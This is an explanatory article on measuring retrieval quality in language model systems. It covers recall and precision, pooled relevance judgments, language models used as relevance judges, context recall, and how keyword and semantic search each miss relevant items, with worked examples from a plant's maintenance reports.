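# What retrieval in language model systems misses: measuring and validating search over documents and tools

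## What do recall and precision mean for a language model's search?

Information retrieval is the branch of computing that deals with finding the items in a large collection that are relevant to a question. Its two basic measures are recall, the share of the relevant items that a search finds, and precision, the share of the items found that are relevant. Both measures are decades older than language models, but they now also apply to searches that language models run themselves. These models search documents, past conversations, log entries and descriptions of software tools, then use the results to answer or act. An "item" can be any of these things, or a passage cut from a longer document.

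### Why a language model searches

A language model works from what it learned in training and from its context window, the text it can refer to while it writes a response. Windows have grown large, with Anthropic's *Models overview* listing one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for Claude Opus 5.5 and the three models beside it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listing 1,050,000 for that model. Many collections are larger. Ten thousand documents of 800 tokens each come to eight million tokens, or eight full windows. At $8 per million input tokens, the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, reading them all would cost $64 for every question. Reading 60 of them would cost about 38 cents.

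Besides saving money, search can improve accuracy. A model's accuracy declines as its context window fills, which Anthropic's *Context windows* calls "context rot", so the model may do worse with everything in the window than with a good selection. Search can also supply new or private information that training cannot. The training data of GPT-6 Astra stops at 30 April 2026 and presumably never included a company's internal files. For such files, OpenAI offers a file search tool. A developer uploads the files, the model decides when to search them, and the answer cites the files it drew on.

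### From request to answer

Suppose a plant holds 10,000 maintenance reports, and an engineer asks an assistant whether a certain valve has ever failed to close. Software has already split the reports into passages and indexed them. In OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, the default passage is 800 tokens long and overlaps the next by 400. The assistant turns the engineer's request into a query, which is often shorter and simpler. The search then scores the passages against the query and sorts them by score.

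The search then applies a cut-off, which is the rank (written k) or the score at which it stops returning items. OpenAI's service returns up to 10 results by default, and the developer can raise that limit to 50. The developer can also set a minimum score, though according to the guide this may exclude some useful passages. Only the results that pass the cut-off go into the context window, where the model uses them to write its answer.

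The scoring step takes two main forms. Keyword search matches words or character patterns. Examples are BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the query words they contain, and grep, a command that finds lines matching a pattern. Semantic search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the query is "When did we go to the moon?". A sentence about eating a moon cake scores highest in keyword search, while a sentence about the first lunar landing scores highest in semantic search, even though it shares no words with the query.

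In agentic search, a language model runs either kind of search. The model writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. In the plant example, it might find in one report that the maintenance crew has a nickname for the valve, and then search for that nickname.

Tool search applies the same methods to the tools a model could call, such as functions that read a calendar or edit a file. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that the tool definitions for five common workplace services take up about 55,000 tokens before the model has done any work. With tool search, the model starts with a search function and perhaps a few frequently used tools, and loads others as it finds them, up to five per search by default. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list and no error, whether no suitable tool exists or the query failed to match one that does.

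### Counting what the search found and missed

A search divides a collection into retrieved and excluded items. The collection also divides into relevant and irrelevant items, where an item is relevant if a named judge, applying a stated standard, decides that it is needed for the question. Suppose that 50 of the plant's 10,000 reports are relevant to the engineer's question, and that the search returns 60 reports, 40 of them relevant.

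| | Retrieved | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not relevant | 20 | 9,930 | 9,950 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The two basic formulas appear in Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a page from a 2008 textbook. Prevalence, the share of the whole collection that is relevant, completes the set:

- precision = relevant items retrieved ÷ all items retrieved = 40 ÷ 60 = 67%
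- recall = relevant items retrieved ÷ all relevant items = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%
- prevalence = all relevant items ÷ all items = 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5%

In practice, precision is easier to measure than recall because their denominators differ. Anyone can work out precision by reading the 60 reports the search returned. Recall requires knowing how many relevant reports exist in total. There are 50, but ten of them are among the 9,940 reports that nobody has opened, about one in every thousand.

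Accuracy is the share of all items that the search classified correctly, which here is (40 + 9,930) ÷ 10,000, or 99.7%. This figure gives almost no information about the misses. A search that returned no reports would score 99.5%. A search that returned all 50 relevant reports and 30 irrelevant ones would score 99.7%, with 100% recall. A search that returned only 20 relevant reports and missed the other 30 would have the same accuracy, because it also makes 30 errors, but its recall would be 40%. The textbook rejects accuracy for this reason, noting that in almost all retrieval problems more than 99.9% of documents are irrelevant.

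Low prevalence can also make a search look better than it is. The ten missed reports are 0.1% of the collection but 20% of the relevant reports, and "we missed a tenth of a percent" could refer to either base. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, distinguish the two percentages, because the share of the collection must be divided by the prevalence to get the share of relevant items. In their example, 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit establishes that missed relevant items make up no more than 0.5% of the collection, which guarantees only that recall is at least 50%.

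Recall and precision also trade off against each other. Lowering the cut-off so that more items pass never reduces recall, but it usually reduces precision. A search that returned all 10,000 reports would have perfect recall, but its precision would equal the prevalence, 0.5%. A tight cut-off limits recall however good the ranking is. If 50 reports are relevant and the search has room for only 10 results, recall cannot exceed 20%.

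### Why misses are harder to see than surplus

A person who reads the 60 retrieved reports will see the 20 surplus ones and can set them aside, but may find no sign that ten relevant reports are missing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call this error profile structurally asymmetric. Later stages cannot review, label or learn from a relevant item that the first stage missed, whereas a surplus item adds work but destroys no information.

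For language models, this contrast is less sharp. Surplus items do more than add work when they are distractors, which resemble a relevant item but are unhelpful or misleading. A missed item may also be found later if something prompts a new search with a different query, though the answer itself rarely does. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that answers a question about a central bank's announcement from the policy statement and the lead news story. It fails to retrieve the updated economic projections, the press conference transcript and the recorded dissents, which are in the same collection. Its answer can still be fluent and entirely faithful to its sources, and would then score well on the usual measures, which test whether the retrieved text supports what the model wrote.

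### Retrieval failure and failure of use

A model can also give a wrong or incomplete answer because it ignored or misread a relevant item that the search returned. This is a failure of use, whereas in a retrieval failure the search never returned the item. The distinction matters because a retrieval failure calls for a better index, query or cut-off, while a failure of use calls for a better model or prompt.

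*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for sorting wrong answers by cause, using two scores. Context recall measures whether the retrieved passages contain what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether those passages support the answer. Low context recall means a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness. Adequate context recall with low faithfulness means the model failed to use what was retrieved. If both are adequate, the reference answer or the judge is probably at fault, and a person should check. On 600 simulated wrong answers with planted causes, the rule classified 306 as retrieval failures and 260 as failures of use, left 34 undecided, and agreed with the planted cause 91% of the time. Real errors are likely to be messier. The rule also requires someone to know what the answer needed. In the paper's example, where an answer overlooks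 an exclusion clause, someone must know that the clause exists. As Joshi and colleagues point out, operators of private systems typically have no such labels, and signals taken from the answer alone cannot distinguish the two failures.

A system can also lose items before and after the search. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, followed 500 questions through each stage of a small system. When the software cut texts into passages of 80 tokens and discarded very short leftovers, the answers to 23 questions were lost before the search. With passages of 140 tokens, the answers to only 3 were lost. After the search, the system packed the results into a limited space. With five results per question, the search found the correct source text for 83% of questions, but the packed text contained the answer for only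 80%. The model then gave the exact answer to 37%. The 37% figure reflects an old model with room for 512 tokens and should not be applied to current ones, but the losses before and after the search are a more general risk. The model never sees a passage that is dropped in packing, yet a log of search results would list that passage as retrieved, so a useful log records what entered the context window.

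Small models, at least, sometimes fail to use the right passage even when it is in their context. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 such failures by four models, the largest with seven billion parameters. In the most common kind, which made up 61% to 100% of failures depending on the model, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. These results don't show how often the far larger models now in use fail in this way.

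### Questions that need one item and questions that need all

Whether 80% recall is good enough depends on the question. If the engineer wants the tightening torque for the valve's bolts, one correct document is enough. If the engineer wants to know how many times the valve has failed, and each of the 50 relevant reports records one failure, a count from the search results will be 40 instead of 50. The Stanford textbook notes that needs also differ between users. Typical web users want a good first page and have no interest in seeing every relevant document, while paralegals and intelligence analysts accept many irrelevant results to find as many of the relevant ones as they can.

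Different measures suit these needs. Write R for the set of relevant items for a query and L for the first k results:

- precision at k = number of items in both R and L ÷ k
- recall at k = number of items in both R and L ÷ number of items in R, averaged over queries
- hit rate at k = share of queries for which L contains at least one item of R
- completeness at k = share of queries for which L contains every item of R

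If three queries need two items each, and the search finds both items for the first query and one for each of the others, hit rate is 100%, recall is 67% and completeness is 33%. Completeness never exceeds recall, and recall never exceeds hit rate. The three are equal when every query needs exactly one item, so a benchmark made up mostly of one-item queries can hide the difference.

In practice, a search can have a high hit rate and still miss many of the relevant tools. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a hit rate of 97.1% but a recall of 59.6% at k = 3, from 140 queries over 121 tools. These figures are best read as approximate, because precision and hit rate are the same quantity at k = 1, yet the paper gives 92.1% for one and 85.0% for the other.

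A method named COLT introduced completeness to tool search, and *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) adopted the measure for a large public benchmark. An example in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026), from the vendor Arcade, shows why it is useful. An agent has to find an issue in a project tracker and then edit it. If the search returns the editing tool without the finding tool, recall is 50% and the task fails. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of missing tools on 60 tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the search had returned every required tool, and on 2 of the other 39. When given every required tool, it completed 26 of those 39, so missing tools explain most of the failures, though not all.

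"Is there any record of this fault?" belongs to both groups, depending on the answer. Any of the plant's 40 relevant reports would support a "yes", but a "no" requires a search that would have found every relevant report, because a single missed one makes the answer false. The problem is worse when relevant reports are rare. If a fault has left only one report, recall for that question is either 100% or zero. A search that finds such reports 80% of the time will return nothing relevant for one in five of these faults, and an assistant that accepts the result will tell the engineer that no record exists.

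## How is recall measured when nobody has read everything?

Calculating the 80% recall in the plant example requires knowing that 50 of the 10,000 reports are relevant, and someone would have to read them all to know that. In the first test collections for search, people did judge every document for every query, as Soboroff and Awad recount in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (2026). Many collections are now too large for this. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of 113.5 million passages. A person who read one passage a minute without stopping would need about 216 years to judge them all for a single query.

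### Pooling

The usual solution is pooling, in which people judge only the items that at least one of several search systems ranked highly. TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has worked this way since the 1990s:

1. The organisers fix a collection and a set of queries, each with a statement of what makes a document relevant.
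2. Teams run their search systems on every query and submit ranked results.
3. For each query, the organisers merge the top results of selected systems (the top 20 in one 2024 evaluation) into a pool without duplicates.
4. Assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, judge every document in the pool.
5. The scoring software counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

Pooling assumes that enough different systems will together find nearly all the relevant documents. If they don't, the recall figures are wrong. Suppose the plant compares three searches for reports of the valve failing to close. Each contributes its top 30 results, and the pool holds 60 different reports. An engineer judges all 60 and finds 32 relevant. The other 18 relevant reports are outside the pool, so they count as irrelevant. Search A returned 24 relevant reports, so its measured recall is 24 ÷ 32,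 or 75%, but its true recall is 24 ÷ 50, or 48%.

Later the plant tries a new search, D, which returns 28 relevant reports. Only 16 are in the pool, so the other 12 count as errors. D therefore looks much worse than A, although it found more.

| | Relevant reports found | Recall with the original pool (32 known) | Recall after judging D's results (44 known) | True recall (50 exist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
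| Search A | 24 | 75% | 55% | 48% |
| Search D | 28 | 50% | 64% | 56% |

Once the engineer judges D's new results, D moves ahead of A. Both recall figures are still too high, because none of the searches returned the remaining six relevant reports.

A search's true recall is a weighted average of its recall on the judged relevant items and its recall on the unjudged ones. If all of a search's results are in the pool, it found none of the unjudged items, so pooling can only overstate its recall. If a new search finds a larger share of the unjudged relevant items than of the judged ones, as D did (12 of 18 against 16 of 32), pooling understates its recall.

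### How much pools miss

Early checks suggested that pooling was reliable for comparing systems. Soboroff and Awad report that Harman and Zobel independently found relevant documents that early TREC pools had missed. These were concentrated in queries that already had many known relevant documents, but they affected all systems about equally. Zobel also estimated how each system would have scored if it had not contributed to the pool, by removing the relevant documents that it alone had found. In the 1996 collection, those documents had raised a system's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most, so a similar new system would have lost little by being left out of the pool.

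This result does not hold for every collection. When a pool is small relative to its collection, documents of one common type can crowd out the others, as happened in a TREC collection from 2005. A system that finds those other documents then gets no credit for them.

Newer search systems also find things that older pools lack. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the gaps in seven public test sets. They collected the top ten passages from each of 25 search systems for 3,657 queries, filtered out the obviously irrelevant ones, and used a method called DREAM to label the remaining 116,622 query-passage pairs. In DREAM, two copies of a language model start from opposite positions on whether a passage is relevant, then criticise each other's arguments for up to two rounds. If they agree, their verdict becomes the label. Three crowd workers voted on the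 3.5% of pairs where the copies still disagreed.

The original test sets listed 6,976 relevant passages, and DREAM added 29,824. On average, 17.1% of the passages in a system's top ten were relevant but unlabelled. The share ranged from 6.5% to 22.3% and was highest for systems that rewrite the query before running BM25. With the new labels, 20 of the 25 systems changed rank, and the hit rate of plain BM25 rose from 42% to 65%. The new labels also explained some cases where a model had answered correctly after its search had apparently failed. Retrieval and answer scores agreed for 70% of queries under the old labels and 84% under the new ones.

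The 17.1% is probably somewhat too high. On 700 cases that experts had judged, DREAM labelled about 8% of the irrelevant passages as relevant. At that rate, roughly 7,000 of its new labels would be wrong. Even with those removed, the original labels would cover only about a quarter of the relevant passages now known. Benchmarks for tool search have similar gaps.

One remedy is to keep judging documents as new systems arrive. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, tested this with 11 search systems on four test sets, using a language model as the judge. To see what happens without the added judgments, they grouped the systems into six families, five built on different embedding models and one using keyword search. For each family in turn, they treated every document that only that family had found as irrelevant,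 as classical pooling would for a new system.

Reusing an old pool put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order: 10 on a collection of COVID-19 research, 8 and 1 on two financial test sets, and none on a set of general questions. Judging the new documents was bound to remove all 19 errors, because the test treated the ranking from the fully judged pool as correct, but the errors still show the risk of reusing a pool. Avoiding them takes moderate effort because systems often return the same documents. The four test sets needed about 650,000 judgments, compared with 1.9 million if each system's results had been judged separately.

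Nelson and colleagues write that their approach leaves no relevant document unassessed, but this is true only of documents that at least one system retrieved. Ban and colleagues found that discoveries levelled off as they added systems, up to 25. This is encouraging if the systems have different weaknesses, but discoveries would also level off if all 25 failed on the same kind of passage.

### Language models as relevance judges

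Judging hundreds of thousands of documents is affordable only because a language model can do it. UMBRELA, the open-source tool that Upadhyay and colleagues used, reproduces a method from Microsoft's Bing search engine, which has relied on model judges alongside human experts since late 2022. It gives the model a query, a passage and a scale:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1: it seems related but contains no part of an answer
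- 2: it contains at least a partial answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains at least a partial answer

The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is, and then output only a score.

LLM judges are often more lenient than people. For 27 queries judged by both NIST's assessors and UMBRELA, the pool averaged 332 passages per query. The assessors gave an average of 84 of these a score of 2 or 3, while UMBRELA gave 110 that score. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to label passages relevant or not relevant. The models overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated only 2% to 11%. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, so low confidence does not reliably flag errors.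 In Ban and colleagues' test on 700 cases, a single larger model recognised 97.5% of relevant passages but only 50.2% of irrelevant ones. A majority vote of three crowd workers recognised 97.8% and 89.9%, respectively.

A more lenient judge can change measured recall even when the search stays the same. Suppose a model replaces the engineer in the plant example and accepts half of the 28 irrelevant reports in the pool. The known total rises from 32 to 46. If the model also accepts three of the six irrelevant reports that search A returned, A's measured recall falls from 75% to 27 ÷ 46, or 59%. Nelson and colleagues similarly found that recall was 17% to 39% lower under their model's judgments than under the published human labels. They attribute the difference to the model's broader notion of relevance.

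Other model judges are too strict. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), a study from Bing, the model rejected 44% of documents under one version of the prompt, while TREC assessors rejected 33%. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 judged matches between images and texts, and missed about a third of those an expert accepted. A strict judge leaves relevant items out of the known total, and if those are the ones a search tends to miss, measured recall goes up. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may judge better. The direction of the error varies with the model, the prompt and the collection, so a team has to compare a sample of the model's labels with human ones to know whether its own judge is too strict or too lenient.

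Errors in judging relevance are especially hard to notice when the search makes the same ones. If one model both runs the search and judges the results, a relevant item that it doesn't recognise can be missing from both the results and the known total, so measured recall stays high. Checking with a second model may not help much, because both models may make the same mistakes. On the COVID-19 collection, Nelson and colleagues compared system rankings from two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with each other (1 means the same order), but GPT-4.1's ranking had a correlation of only 0.69 with the one from human specialists.

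Some evidence counts against the strongest version of this worry. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a test in which researchers hid contradictions in the source passages, so that models working from them wrote answers with errors. Several models then judged the answers against the original passages and, on the whole, did not miss more errors in their own answers than in those of other models. However, the test only covered errors in answers, and a model that judges relevance can still share a search system's criteria for relevance.

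### Can models replace human judges?

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded in 2024 that UMBRELA can replace human judges for measuring a search system's overall quality. They ranked 77 submissions from 19 teams using the model's labels and again using human labels, and the two rankings were close. Having people correct the model's labels, or judge only what the model had not rejected, brought no visible improvement.

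Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed, using the same data. Their argument relies on Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Across all systems, tau was 0.89, but some systems were so weak that any judge could tell them apart from the rest. Among the top 20, tau fell to 0.51, meaning that the model's judgments and people's judgments ranked about a quarter of the pairs in opposite order. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of this may be noise, because people had judged only 27 queries. But researchers who want to show an improvement need a judge that can distinguish between the best systems.

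Their other objection is that a judge and a search system both predict whether a passage is relevant, so a team can build the judge into its system. One team deliberately did this by having GPT-4o judge a pool of results and submitting them in the order of its verdicts. The submission came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human judges. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team reordered its results with UMBRELA. Human judges would rate the results as better than before, so the model is useful for ranking. However, UMBRELA's scores would no longer be a useful measure of quality, because twelve systems would score above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA and only 0.68 to 0.72 under human judges.

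The TREC 2025 results support both sides. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, used longer queries, each split into sub-questions, and scored a passage from 0 to 4 by how many sub-questions it answered in detail. A group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked whole systems much as NIST's assessors did, but matched them less well on single queries. Among the model judges that teams submitted, the best reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human labels. A model's errors on individual passages can evidently cancel out over many queries, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a single search missed something.

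The evidence for using model judges is weaker for recall than for some other measures. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tested model judges on a specialised Brazilian collection, finds them adequate for comparing systems on measures that reward putting relevant items near the top, but inadequate for precision and recall at 10. Nelson and colleagues had better results with recall at 100. The model's rankings of systems correlated with the human rankings at 0.74 to 0.94, although the recall figures themselves were far apart. A model judge can help a team choose between two search systems, but a claim that a search finds 90% of the relevant items needs support from human judgments.

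Some methods divide the judging between people and models. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026), people judge the top three results from each system, and a model judges the results down to rank ten. The model gets some of the human judgments as examples. On one test collection, three examples of relevant passages raised its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) against human labels from 0.76 to 0.88. DREAM instead sends people the cases on which its two models disagree, which is cheaper but misses any error that both models make.

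Evaluations are adopting model judges before the debate about them is settled. The organisers of another TREC 2025 evaluation had planned for NIST's assessors to label the answers of many language models. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST instead wrote reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared the models' answers with those. A new evaluation at TREC 2026, TREC Auto-Judge, is meant to compare many model judges with people, but the human assessments are scheduled for after the 2026 conference. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on answers from the 2025 track, in which UMBRELA's prompt with two open models gave a tau of about 0.5.

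### Context recall

Many developers never build a pool. They use a toolkit such as RAGAS to measure context recall, which the previous section introduced. Someone first writes a reference answer to each test question. A language model splits that answer into separate claims and checks whether the retrieved text supports each one:

context recall = claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports ÷ all claims in the reference answer

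Suppose the reference answer is that the valve failed to close in 2019 and in 2023, both times because of a worn seal. This answer makes three claims. If the retrieved reports cover the 2019 failure and its cause but contain nothing about 2023, context recall is at most 67%.

This score is useful and takes little effort to compute, but it counts claims rather than items. One summary report could support all three claims and give a context recall of 100%, even if the search missed the other 49 relevant reports. The score also covers only what the writer of the reference answer knew. If the valve also failed in 2021 and the writer never found that report, missing it does not lower a search's score.

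Having experts write the reference answers reduces this problem. *Simplifying Requirements Engineering in the Context of the LGPD* (2026) describes a test of software requirements under Brazil's data protection law, for which two specialists in the law validated the reference answers. Some evaluations skip the reference answer and check the claims in the system's own answer. These measure only faithfulness, so an incomplete answer such as the central bank one in the previous section would pass.

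TREC's organisers use a broader version of the same idea, based on what many systems found rather than on one writer's knowledge. They extract short facts, called nuggets, from the relevant documents in the pool and measure how many of the essential ones an answer contains. The score still depends on the judge. In the 2025 track, human assessors found that the top system's answers fully supported 39% of the essential nuggets, but the figure was 48% when a model compared the same answers with the same nuggets.

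### Measures that need no total

Another option is to stop trying to measure recall. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, argue that in a large and changing collection the total number of relevant items is typically unknown, and that simpler measures can predict the quality of the answer about as well. They propose a measure called T:

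T = (1 − α) × relevant items retrieved − α × (irrelevant items retrieved ÷ k)

Here k is the number of results, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the surplus items matter. Calculating T doesn't require knowing how many relevant items exist. If a search returns six relevant and four irrelevant items and α is 0.5, T is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 2.8.

To test T, Schwartz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write answers from the top k results. The same model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an answer written from all the known relevant documents. They compared how closely these scores were followed by T and by the F measure, which combines precision with true recall. T did better than F on scientific abstracts and on single sentences from Wikipedia, worse on web search passages, and about the same elsewhere. They also estimated the total number of relevant documents by counting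 those among the top 2k results. When k was large relative to the true total, this estimate sometimes predicted answer quality better than the true total did. They suspect this is because relevant documents near the top of the ranking are more useful to the model.

This is a good argument for questions that a few documents can answer. The test queries had only 2 to 15 relevant documents each. The argument does not help with a question that needs every relevant item. In the example above, T is 2.8 whether the collection holds 8 relevant items (75% recall) or 60 (10% recall).

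### People disagree too

Every method so far treats human judgments as correct, but people disagree about what is relevant. Soboroff and Awad call relevance "inherently subjective" and note that judges differ from one another and even from their own earlier decisions. Ban and colleagues measured agreement on the cases that DREAM's models could not settle, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Three crowd workers reached 0.50. When they could also read the models' arguments, they reached 0.62, and their majority votes matched experts' judgments more often.

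Disagreement between judges matters less when comparing systems. In TREC's experience, the order of systems stays stable when different people make the judgments, because a stricter or looser judge affects all systems in similar ways. But a change of judge can substantially alter a single system's recall figure. In the original plant example, the search found 40 of 50 relevant reports. Suppose a second engineer decides that a valve that closed slowly did not fail to close, and so rejects ten of the 50. If the search had returned all ten, recall is now 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. If it had missed all ten, recall is 40 ÷ 40, or 100%. Recall by the second engineer's standard could therefore be anywhere from 75% to 100%, even though the two engineers agree on 99.9% of the plant's reports.

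This uncertainty would remain even if someone read the whole collection or judged an audit sample, which is a random sample of excluded items used to estimate what the search missed. Anyone who reports recall should therefore also report who judged the items, by what standard, and ideally how often a second judge agreed about the borderline cases.

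## What do keyword and semantic search each miss?

Keyword search tends to miss relevant items that use different words from the query. Semantic search can find many of them, but it is weaker when relevance depends on an exact name, a number or a combination of conditions. These weaknesses come from how each method scores items.

### How BM25 scores a document

BM25 gives a document a score for each query word it contains and adds up the scores. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, give the formula in this form:

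- score of document D = sum over the query words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × K)
- K = 1 − b + b × (length of D ÷ average document length)
- IDF = log((N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

IDF, or inverse document frequency, makes rare words count for more. N is the number of documents in the collection, n is the number that contain the word, and f is the number of times the word occurs in D. Repeating a word raises the score by less each time, and k₁ sets how quickly the gains shrink. K lowers the score of long documents, which are more likely to contain any given word by chance, and b sets how much document length matters.

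Suppose an engineer searches the plant's 10,000 maintenance reports for "valve stuck". The word "valve" occurs in 2,000 reports, so its IDF is log(8,000.5 ÷ 2,000.5), or 1.39. The word "stuck" occurs in only 100, so its IDF is 4.59. The average report is ten words long, k₁ is 1.2 and b is 0.75, which are common settings. Two of the reports are:

- Report A: "Inlet valve stuck open; cleaned the valve stem and retested."
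- Report B: "Valve failed to close again."

Report A has ten words, so K is 1. "Valve" occurs twice and adds 1.39 × (2 × 2.2) ÷ (2 + 1.2), or 1.91. "Stuck" occurs once and adds 4.59, for a total of 6.50. Report B has five words, so K is 0.625. "Valve" adds 1.39 × 2.2 ÷ (1 + 0.75), or 1.74, and "stuck" adds nothing.

Both reports describe the same fault, but B scores about a quarter as much as A. B also ranks below an irrelevant report, "Tool shed door stuck again", which scores 5.77. A report that reads "Gate jammed open" contains neither query word and scores zero. Lowering the cut-off could bring in report B but not the report about the jammed gate, because a keyword index normally returns only documents that share a word with the query.

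Search software can narrow this gap. Many systems reduce words to their stems, so that "valves" matches "valve", and some add synonyms from a list. Neither step helps with a nickname or description that isn't on the list.

### Exact pattern search

Unlike BM25, grep doesn't score matches. Its pattern can be a plain word or a regular expression, which describes a set of alternatives. For example, `V-?101` matches both "V-101" and "V101", and `stuck|jammed|failed to close` matches any of the three phrases.

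Grep reads everything and doesn't rank results, so it loses no matches to an index or a cut-off. If it returns no lines, the pattern does not occur on any line of the files it read, though they may still describe the fault in a form the pattern doesn't match. Grep is normally case-sensitive, so a search for "valve" skips "Valve" unless the user turns this off. It also misses misspellings, scanning errors and, in its usual mode, phrases that run over a line break. Like BM25, it misses every synonym that the pattern leaves out.

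### What the lawyers believed they had found

A 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, shows how large this kind of miss can be. Blair and Maron tested a keyword system that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The database held about 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages. The lawyers said they needed to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. Paralegals ran the searches, the lawyers read the results, and they revised the queries together until the lawyers were satisfied.

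The lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the database that the searches had not retrieved but that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Average recall was about 20%. Even this was probably too high, because the samples did not cover relevant documents elsewhere in the database. Average precision was 79%, so most of what the lawyers read was relevant, which may have made the searches look more complete than they were.

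The main cause was that people used different words for the same thing. People on one side of the case wrote about an "accident", while those on the other wrote about an "event", an "incident" or a "situation". When Blair and Maron traced one technical device through the files, they found it under several unrelated names and stopped after a week only because they had run out of time.

The system dated from before ranked search was common, and the study covered a single database, so the 20% figure does not apply to modern BM25 search. But BM25 has the same underlying problem, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) introduces with a query containing "car" and a document containing "automobile".

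### How semantic search ranks passages

Semantic search is meant to solve the vocabulary problem by comparing embeddings, also called vectors, instead of words. An embedding model computes the passages' vectors in advance and an index stores them, so the model only has to compute the query's vector at search time.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, you can calculate it by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the query's vector is (0.6, 0.8). A passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96, and a passage at (1, 0) scores 0.6. Real embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of numbers, called dimensions.

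Semantic search scores every passage, even one that shares no word with the query, so "gate jammed open" might rank near the top for "valve stuck". It misses a relevant passage when too many others score higher or when something goes wrong in computing the score.

### Where a semantic search loses items

Cutting documents into passages can separate facts that belong together. For example, a maintenance report might name valve V-101 in its first line and include the sentence "it failed to close again" three pages later. A search for failures of V-101 could miss the later passage because it doesn't name the valve. Overlapping passages help only when the two facts are close together. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) describes another remedy, in which a language model adds a short note to each passage about its place in the document. In Anthropic's tests, the share of relevant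 passages missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7%.

The index can lose items too. Comparing a query with every vector is slow in a large collection, so most systems use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which examines only some of the vectors. One common type, HNSW, links each vector to several neighbours and follows the links towards the query. It can miss a close vector that the links don't lead to. Such an index has its own recall:

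index recall = true k nearest vectors that the index returns ÷ k

If an exact comparison would return 40 of the plant's 50 relevant reports, and the index misses a tenth of those, the search returns 36 and recall drops from 80% to 72%. Index recall is easy to measure because it requires no relevance judgments. A team can run a few hundred queries against every vector and compare the results with those from the index. Perfect index recall means that the search returned the closest vectors, but those may not belong to the relevant passages.

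Filters can also make a search miss documents. Some databases apply a filter only after the index has retrieved its candidates. If the index retrieves 40 candidates and one report in ten is from 2023, a search limited to 2023 will return about four reports, however many the database contains.

The remaining losses come from the embeddings. One problem is that a passage can resemble a question without helping to answer it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ELITE* with questions about novels. For each question, a language model wrote clues that pointed to the answer and misleading sentences that copied the question's structure but contained nothing useful. For all three types of question tested, three of the four embedding models placed the misleading sentences closer to the question, on average, than the clues were. The fourth, which its developers had tuned for retrieval,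 did so for one type. Because the sentences were written for the test, the result shows a tendency in the models but doesn't measure how often real searches fail.

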